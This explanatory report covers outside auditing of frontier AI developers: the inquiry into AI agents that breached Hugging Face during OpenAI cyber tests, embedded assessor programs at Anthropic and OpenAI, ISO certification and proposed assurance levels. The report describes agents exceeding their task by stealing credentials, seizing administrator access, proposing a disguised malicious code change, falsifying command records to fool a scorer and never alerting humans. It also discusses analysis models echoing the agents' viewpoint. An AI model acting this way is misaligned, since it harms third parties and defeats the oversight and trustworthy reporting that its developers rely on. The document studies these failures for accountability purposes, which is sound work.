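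This account of the motive relies on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. The researchers had an AI model analyze 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The general conclusion seems sound, since the messages and assignments on the board also concentrated on the scorer, but I would not rely heavily on the exact split.

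The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and none did so. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of what a command had done. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, and the reasoning around them concerned the scorer rather than human readers. They still matter to an assessor because the transcripts were the main evidence, and the researchers could not rule out subtler forgeries.

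### Where the accounts differ

Before the inquiry, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI stayed closer to that version in its August report, where it wrote that agents had inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. The difference matters because a company can respond to agents stealing answers by protecting the answers better, but if agents try to deceive whatever checks their work, the problem extends to any test that relies on records they can alter.

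Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues do not reproduce them either, but they report that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to the specified flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used another approach. This makes it harder to blame the attack on a carelessly worded prompt.

Outsiders still have only OpenAI's word on the status of the main model. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model". By August 26, OpenAI was calling it an "internal-only research model" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the technical report added that OpenAI had never intended to release it. The terms did not allow the researchers to investigate whether the model had contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data for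 other models.

OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing facts about its conduct. Its technical report records that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

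The outside researchers could not assess any of this. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include checking its claims. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two reports where they overlap. The researchers say one agent found two working Hugging Face logins on July 10, while OpenAI says it found 14. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The public therefore has an outside account of the agents' actions but must rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of the company's own conduct.

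### Reading the records with AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 12 or 13 days to read one transcript and more than 65 working years to read all 1,300. The three people on site had six days, so they had to delegate.

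The researchers gave most of the work to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided free API credits, which pay for use of its models. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $67,000 per day on site. At their request, OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

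GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were investigating the incident with one of the models involved in it. Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge the risks, some of which were ordinary errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which the researchers found only in follow-up work.

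Bias is harder to correct. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change as innocuous. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Using the same model to review its own analysis is a weak check if both copies have the same bias.

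The model could also have lied. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it had recognized as forbidden in its reasoning, and reading their messages might have made it more likely to cooperate again. The researchers saw no specific case of lying, but are not confident they would have noticed one.

They reply that they spot-checked the results, read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, and adjusted their prompts when they found problems. They accept that they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be in a simpler case, but argue that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI. That argument is convincing as a defense of using AI, but less so for relying on a single developer's models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face analyzed its own logs with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that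 anyone can download. It ran the model on its own hardware, so the logs never left the company, and used it to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 events.

A similar model running inside OpenAI could have given a second reading of a sample of transcripts without sending trade secrets to a competitor. It might have been less capable and would have had its own biases, but agreement between two unrelated models would be better evidence than agreement between two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

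### METR's money and independence

METR relies on donations. It tells donors that it does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Its founder, who posts as elizabethbarnes, has written that METR had never accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations. It does accept free model access and tokens, and has received them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR also competes with the companies for staff, because the people who can judge their safety arguments could also work for them.

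METR's researchers could spend the $400,000 in credits only on the inquiry, so it was not income for METR. The credits also gave OpenAI some control over the work. If OpenAI had kept the original speed limit, the researchers could have analyzed much less in six days. An assessor without such a gift would need to find the money elsewhere. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item posted by the California State Senate, mentions the sum alongside the state's plan to designate private verifiers.

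Refusing fees removes one motive for leniency, but METR still depends on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

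Unlike a commercial auditor, METR has no fee to lose, but a developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR again, and other developers might become reluctant to invite it too. METR also has a reason to be candid, because its donors and readers value its independence. The footnote is a sign of candor, though readers can't tell which passages those judgment calls changed.

OpenAI also did not have to act on the findings. It had disabled ExploitGym and shut down the research model before the researchers arrived. OpenAI says their work informed its own analysis, but they had no mandate to judge its repairs or to return later and test them.

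### Failures that nobody has noticed

The inquiry began because Hugging Face had noticed an intruder. It explains that failure in detail, but even a perfect investigation of one known incident cannot show how many similar failures went unnoticed. Suppose outsiders know of four incidents. If companies and victims notice half of all incidents, there have been about eight, and if they notice one in ten, there have been about 40.

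OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the tests during the attack, which suggests that the company may have missed other things. The Decoder reported that METR had separately documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but researchers could not have found them in the records from this inquiry. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used one message board during one week, so an agent that misbehaved on its own, or in June, would probably not have appeared. For example, nothing in the terms would have led the researchers to the Medicare intrusion.

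To estimate the number of unnoticed failures, an assessor would have to examine a random sample of runs that nobody suspected. That requires a large sample and continuing access to a company's records, of the kind METR later gained inside OpenAI. If an assessor checked 3,000 random runs and found no failures, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 fails. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment could still have dozens of failures.

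## Assessors placed inside the companies: the Anthropic and OpenAI programs

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal systems or staff. It can examine ordinary work before anyone suspects a fault, unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and OpenAI started embedded assessor programs in autumn 2026.

OpenAI had already run a similar pilot from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary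 that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no right to independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The first step in his plan was to put outside evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic committed to do. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment with "employee-like access".

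Employee-level access can mean many things. An employee can read internal messages and ask a colleague about a rumor, but may have no access to projects outside their job. METR offered a more precise standard in October, saying evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

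OpenAI issued its own principles for assessors on September 22, which included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a detail that would help a competitor can also be the best evidence of how dangerous a model is.

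### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* added that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

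Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. In return, the team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. These terms are much better for readers than those of the summer trial at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not independently disclose that OpenAI had cut something.

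No other evaluator has terms this good. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR is so far the only one.

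SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The subject is close to what an outsider would most want to know about the CB-2 claim in the September system card, but Anthropic controls whether the review is published. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also arranging work on evaluations and adversarial testing with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

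Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that assessors with an employee's access also have an employee's reading load, so a small team could spend most of its time keeping up. Krell works for a security vendor and welcomed the arrangement as a pilot, but his objection is hard to dismiss. Money is probably not the main obstacle to a larger team, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Qualified people are harder to find, and Anthropic decides how many it will admit.

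### The first reports on Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the embedded team's arrival became public. On October 20 it published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. On November 5 it published a review of the section on automated research and a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The embedded team does not appear in any entry on METR's list of publications through November 5, so it is too early to judge from a finished report how the new publication terms work.

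The longer study, by METR, comes closest to a test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work began well before the embedded program and was separate from it.

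METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that the true figure was between 1.3 and 3 times, and thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 with the same kind of benchmark index because it could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. The difference is small compared with METR's uncertainty, but an outsider with only the public models could not have known about it.

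METR also had evidence that no benchmark provides, such as informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A reader who heard about the polls without the interviews and internal data would have had little basis for discounting them.

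Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. McCandlish admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

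McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it would apply to a careful company with nothing to hide. But it requires outsiders to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR is not selling the models, but outsiders still can't follow the reasoning. One of the redacted parts concerned possible bottlenecks to further progress, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR reported that it had seen no major bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but also that it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times during the work. An independent expert would most want to see the evidence on this point.

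The narrower redaction categories in the October agreement might lead to a fuller report next time, depending on how Anthropic and METR defined them. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and those details are likely to be important in any future study of the same question.

Even with redactions, the study gave Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not on the team, enough information to challenge Anthropic on its own policy. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The question is not quite settled, because the policy's baseline is progress in 2018–2024 and METR used a later one. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Without METR's figure, Anthropic would have had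 more freedom to decide when to raise the subject.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The four assessors have different questions and terms.

| Assessor | Question | Time | Main access | Publication |
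|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months | Selected models, training data, code, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | A first phase covering one run | Samples of models, their work in training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
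| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and what do they miss? | Six weeks | Selected models, evaluations, results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, but no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | A continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems | Selected findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

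Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it said it would send six people to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that it has not happened while OpenAI staff used the models, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To test the first claim, it will examine training records, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and query checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. If a model began to hide its mistakes halfway through training, Apollo could look for the rewards that encouraged this.

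According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it might make the company look bad. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain how missing evidence affects them, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

OpenAI chose a reinforcement learning run for METR to examine. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It will sample the run's records, which could help estimate how often models misbehave without anyone noticing, a question that remained after the Hugging Face inquiry. The estimate would apply only to that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in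 principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a finished model is aligned. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce said it would study how well the tests capture behavior such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. During the first six weeks, Transluce can judge the tests but not whether OpenAI acts on the results. The two organizations intend to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how the results affect decisions to release a model.

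Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software to monitor training, trace unwanted behavior to its causes and help OpenAI correct it. This may make the models safer, but it resembles consulting more than assurance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compared it to contract work and relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Because Goodfire helps build OpenAI's models, and because of OpenAI's reported interest in buying it, Goodfire would struggle to meet the standard of independence that Anthropic announced for its own evaluators, which rules out financial or operational dependence.

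METR takes no fees. OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests, but NPR, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones did not report whether it also pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire a fee, which readers of the eventual reports will need to know.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Researchers soon objected that OpenAI had promised more. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report on Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow. According to Von Arx, only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, those employees needed advance approval, and none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

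The published terms support her on scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assignment was "less expansive". As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So they would not examine whether OpenAI obeyed its rule to halt development of a Critical model, or why staff let a test continue in June after a security alert. A narrow scope can still be useful, because six people with four months might learn more from a few precise questions than from trying to look at everything. But an assessor who finds a lead outside its scope may need OpenAI's permission to follow it.

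Von Arx's claim about staff access is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that assessors would talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needed. It promised Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who could "provide context", but its description of METR's access included no such promise. Her count of two therefore fits the detailed terms, though OpenAI's general statement could cover more.

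Apollo's terms do require advance approval. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo speaks to, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more people. That answers a complaint about too few contacts, but an engineer who thinks a manager has hidden a problem would still have to let the company know before discussing it with Apollo. After the October dismissals, few engineers are likely to take that risk.

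When an approved employee reveals something important, Apollo can publish it only after establishing it independently or obtaining an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that it is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than a plain ban, because readers can see the refusal and might find it suspicious. The requirement also protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact. But by requesting an attestation, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what someone has said, and with a short list of approved contacts, managers might easily guess who.

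OpenAI lists code, training data, documentation and monitoring systems among the resources for assessors, but not internal messages. A company has good reasons to limit access to messages, since they would expose private conversations and unrelated projects. But staff are likely to discuss a warning in messages before anyone writes a formal record. For example, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in May, and an assessor who could search the team's messages might have learned of it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

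Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, also objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Some vetting is inevitable when people will handle secrets that a rival or foreign government would like to steal. But a company could use vetting to keep out a known critic, and readers would see only the names of the people it admitted.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. No official body has set standards, but METR had published proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had agreed to terms close to them. Altman had also set a standard in September. Two of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, argued that OpenAI was now abandoning it. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during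 his last week at the company, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Both have a dispute with their former employer, but the terms support their argument. OpenAI has offered deep access to selected material, which is valuable but is not an employee's access under METR's definition or in the ordinary sense.

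The second part of OpenAI's reply, that the program is a first step, can be tested. If it is true, the Transluce assessment in early 2027 should include information about release decisions, and METR's second assignment should have a broader scope. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits in the first phase might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. These may be the limits Apollo had accepted in November, not new ones. Either way, an inconclusive report would be disappointing, though more honest than one that found no problems.

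### Better discovery, weaker reporting?

Ongoing access should make an assessor more likely to find a fault, but it may also make the assessor less willing or able to report it, because the company controls that access, the assessor's next assignment and some of the report's text.

In the invented example of three auditors, the generalist firm exposed 40% of false claims. Suppose an assessor working inside the company has a 90% chance of discovering a false claim. The public is then better off than with the generalist as long as the assessor's chance of reporting a discovery stays above about 44%. At 60%, the assessor exposes 54% of false claims. At 40%, it exposes only 36%, and its clean reports are weaker evidence than the generalist's. An assessor can therefore lose quite a lot of independence before embedding leaves the public less well informed.

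At OpenAI, the hope of more work may put more pressure on assessors than fees do. METR's second assessment still needs an agreed scope, and Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access. Apollo described its pilot as a first step toward more rights. All three will write their first reports while negotiating with the company for something they want. Even an honest assessor might choose a milder word in a summary, or drop a disputed paragraph, to keep the discussion friendly.

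Contracts can also keep information out of reports, even when no one has changed their mind. In a small example, METR (2025) had originally compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to its advice on making risk thresholds clearer. When OpenAI reviewed the report in 2025, it asked METR to remove the comparison because it considered the draft confidential. METR did so and reported that its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost some evidence about whether OpenAI acts on its assessors' advice.

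The right to describe redactions is probably the best protection in the new agreements. If METR or Apollo can tell readers that a company removed key evidence, the company faces some consequence for doing so. Giving a company time to fix a problem before publication makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but the company does not need that time for a finding that its managers ignored a warning.

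Relying on METR for so much of this work adds another risk. METR is Anthropic's only top-tier evaluator, one of OpenAI's four, a reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports and an investigator of the year's best-known incident. It has earned many of these roles by doing good work. But if METR misjudged something, few others would have enough access to notice, and if it fell out with one of the companies, the public would lose a large part of its independent information.

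Anthropic compared its program to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is clearer with resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work at the plant every day but are employed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. Under the agency's long-standing rules, the operator must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks. The agency also limits how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, because people who work together for long may become reluctant to criticize each other.

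METR's access at Anthropic is fairly similar to this, except in who controls it. A plant operator does not choose its inspectors, approve their reports or decide whether they may return. Operators fund much of the agency's budget, but the law requires them to pay these fees to the agency, so an inspector who reports a fault does not lose a client. The agency can also order a plant to shut down. In the terms reported so far, neither AI company has given its assessors the power to delay a release or demand a repair. After the summer trial, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

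## What an audit covers: ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the proposed AI Assurance Levels

The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their own questions, access and publication rights, so their assessments are hard to compare. Certifiers all check the same requirements from a published standard, and companies can already buy certification. But those requirements concern how a company manages its AI work, so a company can meet them and still build a dangerous model.

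### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to control its work on AI. The organization must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls for those risks, audit itself, and correct the failures it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and recording where data came from. The organization decides how much risk to accept, and it can omit any control if it justifies the omission. The standard sets no limit on what a model can do, so an online shop with a chatbot can hold the same certificate as the developer of a model that can write cyberattacks.

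A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, and the process runs as follows:

1. The certifier reads the company's documents and checks that the company is ready for a full audit.
2. Its auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own documents. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit makes the decision.
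3. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit.
4. The certificate expires after three years unless the company passes a renewal audit.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, bars them from auditing a management system they recently helped to build. In July 2025, ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or America's ANAB, checks that a certifier follows these rules by examining its procedures and watching some of its audits. It can also suspend the certifier's accreditation.

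The question "Who audits the AI auditors?" introduces *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune essay about the White House Accord. Accreditation is one answer. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

Schellman, accredited by ANAB, also certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced the certification in January 2025, about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had policies for assessing and testing its AI, had made people responsible for them, and was following them in the records Schellman sampled, but not that any Claude model is safe. For the CB-2 claim in the September 2026 system card, an auditor of this kind would ask whether Anthropic had a process for judging the risk and whether the right people had approved the result, but would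 not need to know whether the judgment was correct.

If it ran for the usual three years, the certificate was still in force in 2026, when Anthropic's models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. The breaches do not mean Schellman made a mistake. A certified company has to investigate failures and fix their causes, so at the next visit an auditor should ask for proof that Anthropic did so. Such checks can be valuable. An auditor who sampled OpenAI's incident records before the Hugging Face breach might have asked why the warnings of May and June had not been escalated, even without knowing much about language models.

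Certification is weaker on independence, public disclosure and enforcement. The client chooses and pays the certifier. The public can usually see the certificate and its scope but not the audit report, and a company can certify one product or division and leave out the rest. The worst penalty is losing the certificate, and a company can legally keep developing models without one.

### Many assurance firms, few frontier specialists

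The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, but only 84 specialized in it. It estimated that the market employed 12,572 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. In a roadmap the following year, the government listed a shortage of skills and poor access to information about AI systems among the obstacles to the market's growth.

These figures are a poor measure of the capacity to assess the most advanced models. Someone who can check a bank's lending software for bias may not know how to judge whether a model could help design a virus. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at 21–50 staff and Apollo Research at 15–20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with over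 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. The six people Apollo later assigned to OpenAI would have been 30–40% of Apollo's January workforce.

Ordinary security auditing is much better developed, and some leading developers already buy it. A conventional security auditor can check who has the passwords to the servers that hold a model's weights, but finding out whether the model deliberately does badly on tests takes rarer skills. People with those skills often lack time, because developers seldom give them more than a few weeks with a new model, and sometimes only days.

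### The four AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are the authors' own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests and the company's written statements | No glaring problems in one system, if the company is telling the truth |
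| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests; comparison of policy with practice; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Likely to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; the right to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; an account of all major computing use; review of big decisions as they happen | Likely to catch most concealment, but not the most sophisticated deception |
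| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Holds even if a company with large resources tries hard to cheat |

To check Anthropic's CB-2 claim at AAL-1, an auditor could run its own biology tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off and report that it found nothing alarming. At AAL-2, it could also rerun some of Anthropic's tests and look for unfavorable results that Anthropic had left out. The auditor would need AAL-3 to establish with much confidence that Anthropic did not have an undisclosed, more capable model.

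The levels widen from one system to the whole company because an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a developer from accurate findings about one model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one. The company may change a model's tools or filters after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights vulnerable to theft. The Hugging Face breach illustrates the first error, since an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's products would probably not have covered the internal research model behind most of the agents.

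The authors placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers, and work that reached AAL-1 was recent and rare. One example was METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR saw the unredacted text and could tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable. The authors conceded that some other professions would not count such a short engagement as an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

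The embedded programs are an early test of that forecast. METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 with a few features of AAL-3, but METR may not see the models' architecture, which is part of the full access that AAL-3 requires.

An audit at any level can also go out of date. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can stay valid through many new models because it covers the management system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and they want the finding to lapse when any of those conditions changes. They would review a company's governance once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and the model's everyday behavior continuously. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. There is no agreement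 on how large a change should cancel a finding. If every small update did, auditors would never finish, but a loose rule would keep findings in force for models they no longer describe.

More access also cannot make up for a poor test. Huo reported that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested a model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's coauthors, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents. The AALs measure how thoroughly an auditor has looked and how much it has to trust the company, not how well the tests predict real harm.

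### Auditing a company that may be lying

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This assumption makes audits much cheaper and is probably true of most companies most of the time. But a developer under pressure may have strong reasons to hide a problem, and financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud despite their long experience. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 to provide the confidence that governments expect when they verify an arms control treaty, because if the United States and China agreed on safety rules for AI, neither would take the word of the other's companies.

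The main difficulty is checking that a company's list of models is complete, because a dishonest company can leave a model off without forging anything. An auditor can look for hidden models by accounting for the company's computing power, since training a large model takes many chips for a long time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and an auditor can account for 97% of their use over a year. The remaining 3% is about 26 million chip-hours. Meta reported using about 31 million to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its flagship model in 2024. So even an auditor who accounts for nearly all of the computing power could miss a substantial secret model, though not one of the largest.

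Smaller changes are harder still to rule out. An engineer can disable a safety feature with almost no computing power, and a thief can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick. The authors suggest simpler measures for these cases, including surprise inspections and rewards for employees who report something the company has hidden.

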